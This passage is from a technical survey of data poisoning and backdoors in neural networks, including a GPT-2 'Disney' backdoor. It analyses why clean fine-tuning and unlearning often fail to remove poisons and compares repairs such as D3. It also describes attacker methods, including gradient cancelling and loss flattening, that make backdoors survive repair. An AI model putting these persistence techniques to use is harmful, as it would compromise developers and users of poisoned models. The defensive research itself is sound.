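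The clean loss rises only in proportion to ε², because it is at its lowest at θ_c and a small step in any direction barely raises it. The output on a triggered input, however, changes by about −ε · ∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹g, which is proportional to ε. Cutting the poison share from 1% to 0.1% would therefore reduce the effect on a triggered input tenfold and the rise in clean loss a hundredfold. So two nearby solutions can perform almost equally well on clean data but differ noticeably on triggered inputs.

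Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *The Eminence in Shadow* for poisons placed near the boundary between classes. They estimate that these poisons can change the attacked decisions substantially while changing the parameters very little.

### A poison in a model with two weights

A linear model with two weights shows what happens when the loss on the clean data is completely flat in one direction. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Of the 100 training points, 99 are clean, with input (1, 0) and target 1, and one is poisoned, with input (0, 1) and target 5. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the points.

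Least squares fits every point exactly with weights (1, 5). An ordinary input (1, 0) gives the correct output of 1, but adding the trigger changes the input to (1, 1) and the output to 6.

Suppose a developer now removes the poison and fine-tunes on the clean points. The gradient of the clean loss is

∇L_c = (w₁ − 1, 0)

At (1, 5) both entries are zero, so neither weight changes. Even if w₁ were wrong, fine-tuning would correct only w₁, because no clean point contains information about w₂. The clean loss has a flat valley because every point (1, w₂) fits the clean data perfectly. Training from zero without the poison ends at (1, 0), but only because w₂ starts at zero and stays there.

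| Procedure | Final weights | Ordinary output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all 100 points | (1, 5) | 1 | 6 |
| Clean fine-tuning from (1, 5) | (1, 5) | 1 | 6 |
| Clean training from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Clean fine-tuning from (1, 5) for 2,300 steps with weight decay | (0.99, 0.50) | 0.99 | 1.49 |

The clean and poisoned solutions are 5 apart, but this distance depends on the trigger's units. If the trigger is recorded as 100 instead of 1, the poison's input is (0, 100) and w₂ needs to be 0.05. The triggered output is still 6 and clean fine-tuning still fails, although the clean solution is now only 0.05 away.

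A repair of this model has to change w₂, because the ordinary output is w₁ and the triggered output is w₁ + w₂, and both can equal 1 only if w₂ = 0. A repair need not change w₂ if the model has a third input that always copies the second. Training from zero then gives weights (1, 2.5, 2.5), and a developer can repair the model by changing only the third weight, to −2.5. The third weight then cancels the second, as the spare neuron did in the earlier repair.

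### What moves the second weight

Weight decay works without any information about the trigger. With a decay of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w₂ by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999, so reducing it from 5 to 0.5 takes ln 10 / 0.001, or about 2,300 steps. A step size of 1.9 would reduce this to about 120 steps, but anything above about 1.98 would make w₁ diverge, because the curvature of the loss is about a hundred times greater along w₁ than along w₂.

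Clean data can have the same effect if they vary along the trigger's direction. Suppose one of 100 clean points has input (1, 1) and target 1, like an ordinary photograph of a stop sign with a yellow note on it. The clean loss then has a curvature of about 0.01 along the valley, and fine-tuning with the original step size again needs about 2,300 steps. More such points would reduce the number of steps.

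A developer who knows the poison can correct the model much faster. At (1, 5) the model fits the poison perfectly, so the poison's gradient is zero and an influence formula that only subtracts this gradient would change nothing. Correcting the poison's target to 0 gives a gradient of 0.05 for w₂. Multiplying by the inverse curvature, 1/0.01, gives a correction of 5, so a single update restores (1, 0). Malekmohammadi and colleagues use this kind of update to correct false labels. They describe the parameters along which the training loss is flat as the hardest to update during unlearning, and here w₂ is both the flattest parameter and the only one that needs to change.

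The poison itself also took a long time to learn. Training on all 100 points from zero with a step size of 0.1 would need about 2,300 steps to raise w₂ to 4.5. After 100 steps w₂ is only 0.48, while w₁ is already almost exactly 1. Halder and colleagues describe this effect with the factor

(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

where λ is the curvature in some direction and T is the training time, or step size times number of steps. In steep directions the factor soon reaches its final value of 1/λ. In flat ones it is still close to T, so the poison has had little effect. They conclude that a poison's influence keeps growing as longer training reaches flatter directions. Stopping early would limit the poison in this example, but fine-tuning afterwards does not reverse the process. The poison supplied all the curvature along w₂, and once the developer deletes it, nothing pulls the weight back.

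### A theorem in favour of clean fine-tuning

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, prove that clean fine-tuning does remove a backdoor. They consider an attacker who poisons the data once and a developer who then fine-tunes on fresh clean data from the original distribution. They assume that the clean loss and the loss on the poisons are both strongly convex, with curvatures of at least σ_c and σ_q. They first bound the distance to the clean solution:

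‖θ_p − θ_c‖ ≤ ε · ‖∇L_q(θ_c)‖ / (ε · σ_q + (1 − ε) · σ_c)

This is the bound derived above, but without the factor of 2 and with m written out as a mixture of the two curvatures. By the theorem, stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 1/(σ_c · t) at step t then gets arbitrarily close to θ_c, given enough steps.

This theorem doesn't cover the two-weight example because it assumes that the clean loss is strongly convex. In the example, σ_c = 0 and the theorem's step size is undefined. But the loss on all 100 points is strongly convex, with curvatures of 0.99 and 0.01, so a developer who checked the curvature with the poison still in the data might wrongly conclude that clean fine-tuning would work.

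Weight decay of 0.01 makes the clean loss strongly convex too, so the theorem applies, but its step sizes would be extreme. The first would be 100, which takes w₂ from 5 to 0 but also takes w₁ from 1 to 0. The next would take w₁ to 50. The theorem rules out such large moves by assuming that the parameters stay within a bounded region.

The proof also needs repair. Its central inequality comes from expanding the squared distance to θ_c after one step, but Li and colleagues apply it to the distance itself, and they use a constant for the smoothness of the loss where the largest gradient length G belongs. Correcting both gives

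E‖θ_T − θ_c‖² ≤ G² / (σ_c² · T)

where E is the average over the random choice of examples and T the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many steps, and not twice as many as the published version implies.

The poison share ε also drops out of the corrected version. In the published proof, it enters through the starting distance, which Li and colleagues assume is larger than a second term that does not depend on the poison. In the corrected version, the starting distance cannot exceed that term, because every point in a bowl with curvature σ_c and gradients no longer than G is within G/σ_c of the bottom. So fine-tuning does succeed under strong convexity, but the proof does not show that more poison requires proportionally more steps. With full gradients and a fixed step size, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance. In the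 example, starting from w₂ = 50 instead of 5 would add 2,300 steps.

### Flat directions in deep networks

Deep networks cannot satisfy the theorem's main assumption, that the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss has only one lowest point, but reordering a network's neurons gives different parameters with the same loss. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) cites this symmetry as one reason to judge unlearning by a model's outputs rather than by how far its parameters are from those of a retrained model.

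Simple counting suggests that flat directions are also very common. A network trained on 50,000 images in ten classes has 500,000 output values to fit. If it has 10 million weights and fits these values exactly, at least 95% of the directions in parameter space are flat, meaning the loss has no curvature along them.

Halder and colleagues estimated the curvatures in a language model with 168 million parameters. After adjusting for the optimiser's scaling, they found that the number of directions with a curvature below a small threshold is roughly proportional to the cube root of that threshold, so a threshold a thousand times smaller would still leave about a tenth as many directions. The estimate becomes numerically unreliable at the smallest curvatures.

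They also have indirect evidence from pre-training. If the loss were smooth and curved upwards in every direction, damage to clean performance should grow with the square of the poison share. In their runs it grew roughly as a power of the share, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to many flat directions combined with limited training time, but this is still a hypothesis for language models. The runs used random corruption and measured only clean performance, so they do not show where a backdoor would lie.

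The condition behind EPIC's theorem suits deep networks better than strong convexity, because it allows flat valleys. The clean loss in the two-weight example satisfies it with a constant of μ = 1. It guarantees that clean fine-tuning reaches zero clean loss, but not that it reaches θ_c. It also limits how far fine-tuning can travel. With very small steps, the whole path from θ_p has length at most

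√(2 · L_c(θ_p) / μ)

If the poisoned model already has a clean loss of 0.01 and μ = 0.5, the parameters move by at most 0.2. A successful backdoor leaves the clean loss low, so cautious fine-tuning on similar data will usually end near the poisoned solution.

Such a short move may still be enough if it changes the right weights. Clean data give no gradient to the weights of a neuron that is inactive on clean inputs, just as they gave none to w₂. But unlike the two-weight model, a deep network has earlier layers whose weights do receive gradients from clean data. Changing those weights can alter the neuron's inputs so that the trigger no longer activates it. How often this happens depends on how much the trigger has in common with ordinary inputs, so it cannot be predicted from theory alone.

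*Position* (2026), a paper on what counts as unlearning in language models, cites tests by Pawelczyk and others in which existing repair methods often failed to remove the poisoned behaviour.

### Methods designed to stay near the previous model

Some training methods stay near their starting point deliberately. In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks, and a penalty on large changes keeps it from forgetting the earlier ones. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse updates of the form

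w_t = argmin over w of [ L_t(w) + ½ · ‖w − w_(t−1)‖²_H ]

where L_t is the loss on the current task and the matrix H sets how strongly the penalty resists movement in each direction.

In a direction where the clean loss has curvature λ and the penalty is h, each clean task multiplies the remaining error by h/(λ + h). If λ = 0, error from a poison already in the model never shrinks. If λ = 0.01 and h = 1, reducing the error to a tenth of its size takes about 230 clean tasks.

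The same penalty is useful if the previous model is clean. Starting from (1, 0) in the two-weight example, one task containing all 100 points would raise w₂ only to 0.05 with h = 1, instead of 5. But an attacker who keeps poisoning new tasks will gradually overcome the penalty. After a hundred such tasks, w₂ would be about 3.2.

Hu and Duan prove that if an attacker poisons a constant share of all tasks and can shift the data systematically, then in some cases no choice of H guarantees that the model converges to a good solution. The developer cannot distinguish the attacker's shift from a real change in the data. The same limit on convergence applies if the attacker adds only random noise, provided that the attacker's budget for each task grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks.

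They show that, for bounded noise without a systematic shift, an attacker does the most damage by aligning the noise with the direction to which the trained model is most sensitive. Their defence chooses H to reduce that sensitivity. If the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks, the defence instead compares successive updates and rejects a suspicious task entirely, which amounts to an infinite penalty. These results concern attacks that worsen a model's general performance, not backdoors. They still show that the benefit of staying close to the previous model depends on how clean that model is.

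### Backdoors in models that keep changing

Li and colleagues also tested whether backdoors fade in real networks. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on half of either CIFAR10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. By default they poisoned 10% of the images, using a patch, a blended image or the warping attack WaNet, and each backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model 15 times on clean images, each time rotating the MNIST digits by a further 4 degrees or slightly shifting the CIFAR10 colours.

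Attack success gradually fell in all cases, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. Li and colleagues measured how many updates a backdoor lasted before its success rate dropped below 50%. Backdoors planted during the initial training usually lasted longer than those planted during a later update, perhaps because they had become part of more of the network's features. Backdoors with more visible triggers also lasted longer.

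The theorem assumes that the clean data come from the original distribution, but in these tests they did not. Larger changes in the data made the backdoors fade faster. The bound on the length of the path suggests that this happens because changing the data raises the clean loss at the poisoned solution, so fine-tuning has further to go and is more likely to disturb the backdoor. A developer whose fine-tuning data closely resemble the original training set may therefore see less improvement.

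The effect of the poison share also differed from what the published theorem predicts. Raising the share from a low level made the backdoor last longer, but raising it beyond some point made the backdoor fade sooner, and at high shares a single update removed it. Li and colleagues suggest that the relationship is more complicated in deep networks. These results do not contradict the corrected theorem.

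Raising the learning rate, which sets the step size, from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors within a single update, but after 15 updates accuracy had fallen from 99% to 91% on MNIST and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR10. A schedule that raised the rate from zero to 0.5 and then lowered it removed most backdoors just as quickly, and kept accuracy at 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR10. Training for 20 epochs per update instead of 5 had little effect, but this only quadrupled the training time, whereas the learning rate increased by a factor of up to 100.

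Unlike in the two-weight example, weight decay alone probably doesn't explain why the backdoor faded in Li and colleagues' experiments. They used a decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, which makes the effective steps about ten times larger. If each CIFAR10 update used all 25,000 remaining images in batches of 512, decay alone would shrink an idle weight by only about 1.2% per update at the default learning rate of 0.01. This is far too little, so the changing images probably altered the backdoor's weights or the features that feed into them. Under the learning-rate schedule that peaks at 0.5, decay would shrink an idle weight by about 26% in one update, which could contribute to the repair but would not usually complete it.

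Li and colleagues did not measure how far the parameters moved, but a learning rate of 0.5 ruined CIFAR10 accuracy when they held it constant. The schedule therefore probably moved the network far from the poisoned solution before the falling rate let it settle. If so, their most effective repair worked by leaving the area around that solution.

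## Experiments on repairing poisoned models

Only experiments can show whether a short move away from the poisoned solution changes the right weights. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran such experiments under conditions that favour the defender. They poisoned a model, gave each repair method a complete list of the poisons, and compared the result with a model retrained without them. Each repair could use up to a tenth of the original training's computation, because a repair that needs as much computation as retraining has no purpose.

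The experiments used two models. ResNet-18, an image classifier, was trained on CIFAR10 for 100 epochs, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, was trained on 25,000 film reviews for 10 epochs. A repair could last up to a tenth as many epochs as the original training, which meant 10 for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2.

### Eight repairs and four kinds of poison

The eight methods differ in whether they use the poisons and in which weights they can change.

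| Method | What it does | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the remaining data | All |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise added to each step | All |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poisons | All |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the poisons and lowers it on the remaining data | All |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to agree with the original model on the remaining data and disagree on the poisons | All |
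| SSD | Shrinks weights with a high importance ratio | Selected weights |
| CFk | Continues training on the remaining data | Last k layers |
| EUk | Resets the last k layers and trains them again on the remaining data | Last k layers |

In most tests, the poisons made up 1.5% of the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 with gradient matching, which targets one chosen image and is the attack EPIC was designed to stop. They attacked GPT-2 with a backdoor, giving false labels to the 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney".

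For an untargeted attack they chose gradient cancelling. The attacker first finds parameters θ_low with poor test accuracy, then alters the poisons until

g_clean(θ_low) + g_poison(θ_low) ≈ 0

where the two terms are the average gradients on the clean data and on the poisons. Training that arrives at θ_low then has no reason to leave. The researchers placed no limit on how much the attacker could alter each image, and preparing the poisons took about a week.

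The fourth attack does no harm at all. It adds random noise ξ to some training images and leaves their labels alone. The network's accuracy hardly changes, but its weights retain a trace of the noise, which the researchers measure with

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original, noiseless image and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the network never saw ξ, I has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one test with 750 noisy images, the average was 0.346 away from zero before repair and 0.234 away after noisy gradient descent. That is a weak signal for any single image. An auditor willing to accuse 1% of unused noise patterns would catch about 2.4% of the real ones before the repair and 1.8% after it. Over 750 images, though, an average of 0.234 is more than six standard errors from zero, so the trace was certainly still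 there.

A common check on unlearning, which looks for unusually low loss on the deleted examples, missed most of these traces. The traces matter for privacy, but they matter less to a defender who only wants the model to behave normally, since a model can carry a trace of harmless noise and still have high clean accuracy and no working attack.

### Untargeted damage is easier to repair

No method matched retraining on every test, which is what the paper's title refers to. Several methods did well on some tests, and gradient descent came closest to undoing the untargeted attack. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR10 after 10 epochs of repair.

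| Model | 750 poisons | 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| CFk | 71.20% | 63.80% |
| EUk | 49.90% | 43.26% |
| Retrained without the poisons | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Gradient descent recovered 80% of the lost accuracy with 750 poisons and 87% with 1,250. SCRUB recovered about half with 750 and about three quarters with 1,250, so the paper is too harsh in saying that it completely fails against this attack. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing.

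Gradient descent and CFk train on the same images for the same number of epochs and differ only in which layers can change, so the gap between their results reflects the effect of fixing the early layers. With those layers fixed at their poisoned values, accuracy ended below that of the unrepaired model. EUk gave the network new final layers and still reached only 50%, although it was gaining more than a point per epoch when the budget ran out. Both results suggest that the poison had damaged the features in the early layers, and that changing the final layers could not make up for it in the time allowed. These experiments come close to testing whether a repair can leave important weights alone, but the researchers chose which weights to fix by their position in the network, not by their importance for the poison.

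The accuracy listed for retraining rises with the number of epochs allowed, from 87.04% at two to 89.24% at ten. If these networks started from random values and trained for only that long, retraining beat every repair given the same number of epochs, which would cast doubt on the value of starting from the poisoned model.

Results against the other attacks were worse and less consistent. Models repaired with gradient descent stayed highly accurate on clean images but typically kept the effects of gradient matching and the noise. Gradient ascent weakened both effects in ResNet-18 but did not help GPT-2. EUk and noisy gradient descent reduced the noise's effect in GPT-2 when it had a classification layer, but did not remove the "Disney" backdoor when the same model generated its answer as text. SSD had removed the white-patch backdoor in Goel and colleagues' experiments, but it worked less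 well than retraining against gradient matching, which has no trigger.

Continued training on clean data should work better against untargeted attacks, because these succeed by raising the loss on clean data. Following the gradient to lower that loss therefore reduces the damage. The other attacks barely raise this loss, so its gradient does little to correct them.

*MUBox* (2025) also gives the defender a complete list of the poisons, and tests repairs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 after an attacker has changed the labels of 2,500 or 5,000 images. ℓ₁-sparsity, which penalises the total size of the weights during further training, best balanced accuracy against forgetting. Like weight decay in the two-weight example, this penalty can change a weight that clean data do not affect. Another method, PGU, kept its accuracy with 2,500 false labels but not with 5,000. In a separate backdoor test with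 5,000 poisons, the ranking of methods again depended on the attack.

### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose that poisons move a model further than ordinary examples do, so a repair with a limited number of steps can't move it all the way back. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on features from ResNet-18. Its loss is convex and has a single lowest point, so the distance between the models with and without the poisons is well defined. The sum of the absolute changes in the weights was much larger when they removed poisons than when they removed the same share of random clean images, for both targeted and untargeted poisons.

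For the untargeted attack, the gap between gradient descent and retraining shrank from 3.4 points after two epochs to 1.5 after ten. This is consistent with distance being the only obstacle, since more steps would then overcome it. In other tests, however, extra steps did not help EUk remove more of the poison.

Their second suggested explanation is that poisons shift the model in directions at right angles to everything the clean examples can influence. Gradient updates on clean data then could not reverse the shift, however long they continued, so a repair would have to use the poisons themselves. The two-weight model behaves exactly this way.

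The researchers tested this idea on a simple linear regression, not a deep network. They found that the direction in which clean data would push the model was nearly at right angles to the direction it had to move to forget the poisons. They then made the same comparison for a set of random clean examples, chosen so that forgetting them required a shift of the same size. This is a good control because it holds distance fixed and varies only direction.

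Clean data may still be useful for a repair when the two directions overlap only slightly. Suppose the clean loss has a curvature of 1 along one direction and 0.0001 along another, and a repair has to move the model by 0.1 along the first and by 5 along the second. The gradient is the curvature times the distance, or (0.1, 0.0005), which is almost 89 degrees from the required move of (0.1, 5). Training on clean data would still complete the repair, but with a step size of 1 it would need about 23,000 steps to cover nine tenths of the longer distance. If the second curvature were exactly zero, training would never cover that distance. The angle at the start of a repair cannot be used to distinguish slow progress from no progress along the second direction. A developer can address slow progress with more computation or a better optimiser, but zero curvature calls for different data or a different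 objective.

Methods that use the poisons can fail too, as gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB each did on some attacks. The poisons' gradients are small at the start, as in the two-weight example. Once gradient ascent has moved away from the poisoned solution, its objective has no stopping point, which may be why it destroyed the classifier in the untargeted test.

### Fine-tuning inside the backdoor's region

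Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, studied why fine-tuning so often fails when the defender has clean data but no list of poisons. They fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers and then examined a straight line through the weights before and after:

θ_t = θ_p + t · (θ_ft − θ_p)

Here θ_ft are the fine-tuned weights. The poisoned model lies at t = 0 and the fine-tuned model at t = 1, and the researchers extended the line to t = 2. At each point they measured the clean loss and what they call the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives triggered images the attacker's label.

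Between 0 and 1, the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four attacks, so those attacks still worked. The exception was the white patch from *BadNets*. A little beyond 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply for several attacks while the clean loss hardly changed, which means fine-tuning had moved the model in a useful direction but stopped too early.

Wei and colleagues explain the rise by assuming that the poisoned weights minimise the backdoor loss L_b. The gradient of L_b is then zero at θ_p, and to second order

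L_b(θ_t) − L_b(θ_p) ≈ (t²/2) · (θ_ft − θ_p)ᵀ H_b (θ_ft − θ_p)

where H_b is the matrix of second derivatives of L_b. Going twice as far along the line multiplies the increase by four.

They conclude that the backdoor loss grows as the weights move away from their initial values, but this does not hold for every direction. At a minimum of the backdoor loss, H_b can have zero curvature in some directions, and moving the weights along those directions leaves the loss unchanged. In the two-weight example, the loss on the poison depends only on w₂, so a repair could move w₁ any distance and leave the poison fully effective. The formula supports a weaker claim, that moving the weights further helps when they move in a direction with positive curvature.

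### Pushing the weights away

The defence Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) starts from the aim of moving as far as possible from the poisoned weights while keeping the clean loss below a limit ε. As stated, this aim has two flaws. A model that moves far using only a little clean data may overfit that data. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant can also make the distance large, but may leave the network's predictions unchanged.

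D3 therefore measures distance only on some of the weights, θ_s, and holds their overall size fixed. In the main tests θ_s consists of the network's linear layers. The method then minimises

−‖θ_s − θ_p,s‖ + λ · max(0, L_c(θ) − ε)

with λ = 10 and ε = 0.1. While the clean loss L_c is below 0.1, only the first term acts, and it pushes θ_s away from its poisoned value θ_p,s. When the clean loss rises above 0.1, the second term pulls the network back towards correct answers. After every step the method rescales θ_s to its original size. This also limits how far it can go, because the greatest possible distance between two sets of weights of size R is 2R, when one is the exact negative of the other.

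D3's distance term applies only to the linear layer, but the other layers can change too. A convolutional classifier uses the linear layer to turn its features into labels, so pushing that layer away from its old values probably forces the earlier layers to reorganise the features. If so, D3 changes much more of the network than the layer its distance term covers.

Wei and colleagues tested D3 on CIFAR10 with 10% of the images poisoned and 2,500 clean images for the repair. The table gives attack success rates for five of their seven attacks. The low-frequency attack adds a smooth pattern that is hard to see, and the input-aware attack uses a different trigger for each image. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model towards flat regions of the loss.

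| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Adversarial neuron pruning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 95.03% | 1.48% | 4.88% | 2.28% | 0.74% |
| Blended image | 99.92% | 96.11% | 84.88% | 11.61% | 0.22% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 17.10% | 2.22% | 1.31% | 0.04% |
| Low-frequency | 99.28% | 78.44% | 39.99% | 6.89% | 1.31% |
| Input-aware | 98.26% | 1.72% | 1.32% | 1.54% | 0.06% |

D3 lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points on these attacks and raised it by about 2 points on WaNet and the input-aware attack. It worked with 2,500 synthetic images in place of real ones. Across poison shares from 1% to 20%, it kept attack success below 1.5% for the three attacks tested.

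These are excellent results, but ordinary fine-tuning also worked better than would be expected if poisoning trapped the model. It almost completely removed two of the five backdoors and mostly removed a third one. Fine-tuning was enough against the white patch, without any deliberate push on the weights.

Some attack success rates after D3 are also lower than a normal network's would be. A classifier with 93% accuracy gets 7% of images wrong, and if those errors are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, about 0.8% of images land in the attacker's class by accident. The rate after D3 on WaNet was 0.04%. The repaired model may therefore have learned to avoid the attacker's class when the trigger is present, rather than to ignore the trigger as the clean solution would. The main results do not include how many triggered images went back to their correct class, but a plot of the network's features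 for BadNets shows triggered images returning to the clusters of their true classes.

The effect of the multiplier λ supports the idea that pushing the model away from its poisoned state is what protects it. Raising λ gives more weight to clean accuracy and less to distance from the poisoned model. Attack success for the blended image was 0.22% at λ = 10, 4.28% at 30 and 23.36% at 40, while clean accuracy rose by only half a point over the whole range. Setting λ slightly too high to preserve accuracy can therefore lose much of the protection.

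### An attacker who flattens the loss

If fine-tuning fails because the backdoor survives throughout a region around the poisoned weights, an attacker could try to widen that region. Wei and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model towards weights whose loss stays low after a small disturbance. A larger budget requires the loss to stay low under larger disturbances. The table gives attack success for *BadNets* after each repair, with the ordinary attack in the first column.

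| Repair | Ordinary attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.48% | 26.30% | 33.01% | 71.24% |
| FT-SAM | 2.28% | 17.74% | 36.34% | 54.79% |
| D3 | 0.74% | 0.76% | 0.72% | 1.24% |

The trigger is the same white patch in every column, and only the training that planted the backdoor differs. With that change alone, fine-tuning went from removing the backdoor to mostly failing. This is the study's clearest evidence that the shape of the loss around the poisoned weights affects whether a short repair works. It also shows that an easily removed backdoor can be made hard to remove without changing the poisoned images.

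Other attacks followed this pattern less closely. On WaNet, attack success after fine-tuning stayed between 16% and 21% at every budget, about the same as for the ordinary attack. On the blended image, fine-tuning had already failed without flattening, and flattening made it no worse, but attack success after FT-SAM rose from 12% to between 73% and 92%. With D3, attack success stayed below 3% in every case.

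This attacker has to control how the model trains, including the choice of optimiser, so someone who can only add images to a data set cannot carry out the attack. The threat is more realistic for a developer who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

An attacker who knows that D3 pushes on the linear layers could attack it more directly than by flattening. They could try to plant a backdoor that works with many different settings of those layers, for instance by making triggered images look like the target class earlier in the network. The flattened models test resistance to general movement, but were not built around that weakness.

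### Repairs that do not last

A low attack success rate straight after a repair does not show whether the weights still contain what the model learned from the poison. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers forget chosen training examples, which brought accuracy on those examples down to about 50%. When they then fine-tuned the models on only the remaining training data, accuracy on the forgotten examples rose to nearly 100%.

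The forgotten examples were ordinary images, not poisons, so the result does not show that backdoors return in the same way. In earlier work, Li and colleagues found that backdoors slowly faded during fine-tuning on changing clean data. This difference may arise because a forgotten photograph of a dog shares most of its features with the remaining dog photographs, so training on those can restore the model's memory of it, but clean data contain nothing like the trigger. A clean-label poison is more like the forgotten photograph, so a repair of that kind of attack may be less secure.

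*Position* lists other changes that can bring back information a language model appeared to have lost. One is quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. Rounding is especially likely to undo repairs that stay very close to the original model. If a repair moves a weight from 0.031 to 0.034 and quantisation then keeps two decimal places, both values become 0.03 and the change is lost. A method that changes a few weights by a lot is less vulnerable to this than one that changes many weights by a little.

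The choice of test inputs also matters. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared models that had unlearned some images with models retrained without them. On CIFAR10, for more than 7% of the forgotten images, a tiny alteration produced a version that the unlearned model still classified correctly and the retrained model did not. They also prove that such disagreements must occur when inputs have many dimensions, but the proof assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. Their concern is privacy, but the equivalent precaution for a backdoor would be to test variations of the trigger as well as the trigger itself, since Li, Han and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger could also activate a backdoor.

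### Distance, loss basin or particular weights

Removing a backdoor does not appear to require leaving the loss basin, meaning crossing a ridge of higher clean loss. On the line that Wei and colleagues examined, the clean loss fell all the way from the poisoned model to the fine-tuned one and hardly changed just beyond it. The white-patch backdoor disappeared before the fine-tuned model was reached, and others disappeared soon after it. The experiments with flattened models concern a different region, the one in which the backdoor keeps working. A repair has to leave that region by definition, so this requirement is no use as a prediction.

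Some evidence suggests that repair depends on how far a model's weights move. Moving further along the fine-tuning line weakened backdoors, and so did giving more weight to the distance term in D3. Wei and colleagues also show that D3 changed the weights of a selected layer more than fine-tuning did. But clean data or the D3 objective determined the direction of movement in every case, and no test moved a model equally far in a random direction for comparison. The published comparisons also do not relate each attack's success rate to the distance its model moved, so they do not show whether fine-tuning removed *BadNets* but not the blended-image attack because it moved the *BadNets* model further.

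The evidence that particular weights matter is more direct. In the untargeted test, gradient descent repaired most of the damage, while CFk, with the same data and number of epochs, repaired none because it could not change the early layers. SSD succeeded on patch backdoors by changing selected weights and leaving the rest at their poisoned values. In the linear regression, clean data reversed one of two equal-sized shifts much better than the other. Which weights a repair changes, and in what proportions, therefore seems to predict recovery better than how far it moves them. Distance may still be a useful aim for a defender who does not know the right direction, because D3 did well without any knowledge of the trigger.

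None of these studies compares all three explanations on the same models. A direct comparison could repair one poisoned network by several methods and record, for each, the distance moved, the highest clean loss along the line back to the poisoned weights, and the change in the weights with the highest importance ratios. It would then test how well each measurement predicts accuracy on triggered images. A stronger test would run D3 twice, stopping at the same distance both times, but freeze the high-ratio weights in only one run.

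## What happens when some poisoned data remain

A developer who retrains on selected data relies on the missed poisons being harmless. Goel and colleagues found that 100 missed images with a white patch could plant the backdoor again, while Zhao and Wressnegger's coresets contained up to about 150 poisons and the attacks still mostly failed. The outcome therefore depends not only on the number of missed poisons but also on whether the clean data counteract the change that the attacker wants.

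### A minimum share of poison

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much poison an attacker needs to make training end at chosen parameters w. Let ε be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. As in the gradient cancelling attack, training can settle at w only if the average gradients there cancel:

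g_clean(w) + ε · g_poison(w) = 0

If the clean data pull hard away from w and each poison can pull back only so far, a small ε cannot satisfy this equation. Lu and colleagues derive a threshold for logistic regression, which classifies an input x by the sign of w·x. Let t be an example's margin, meaning w·x multiplied by its label of −1 or +1, so that t is positive when the model is right. Multiplying the equation by w reduces each example's gradient to a single number, −t/(1 + eᵗ). This number can be very large for an example that the model gets badly wrong, but it never falls below about −0.28. A poison can therefore offset at most 0.28, whatever it contains, and the attacker needs

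ε ≥ τ = max( w·g_clean(w) / 0.28, 0 )

Suppose the attacker's parameters misclassify 10% of the clean examples with a margin of −3 and classify the rest correctly with a margin of 3. Then w·g_clean(w) is 0.158 and τ is about 0.57, so the attacker needs about 57 poisons for every 100 clean examples. If the parameters misclassify only 1%, w·g_clean(w) is negative and the threshold is zero. Any share of poison can then be enough if the attacker can use inputs of any size.

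Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on four clusters of points in a plane, which logistic regression normally classifies perfectly. They chose target parameters that misclassify every point, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero only when the share of poison reached τ. Ordinary least squares has no such threshold, because a label can be any number and a single poisoned point can therefore move the fitted weight as far as the attacker likes. With 100 clean points at x = 1 and y = 1, one poisoned point at x = 1 with the label 203 moves the weight from 1 to 3.

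The threshold protects against parameters that damage ordinary performance. A backdoored model classifies clean data well, so the threshold will usually be zero for a backdoor.

Even against untargeted attacks, the threshold gives less protection than it seems to. For neural networks, exceeding it is necessary but not sufficient for an attack to reach a particular set of parameters w, and the threshold applies only to that w. Lu and colleagues picked parameters for a ResNet-18 that lowered its CIFAR10 accuracy by 21.7 points, and estimated a threshold of 1.29, or 129 poisons per 100 clean images. (The bound they can prove is about four times lower.) With just 3 poisons per 100 clean images, their attack could not reach those parameters, but training still ended at others that lowered accuracy by 13.7 points.

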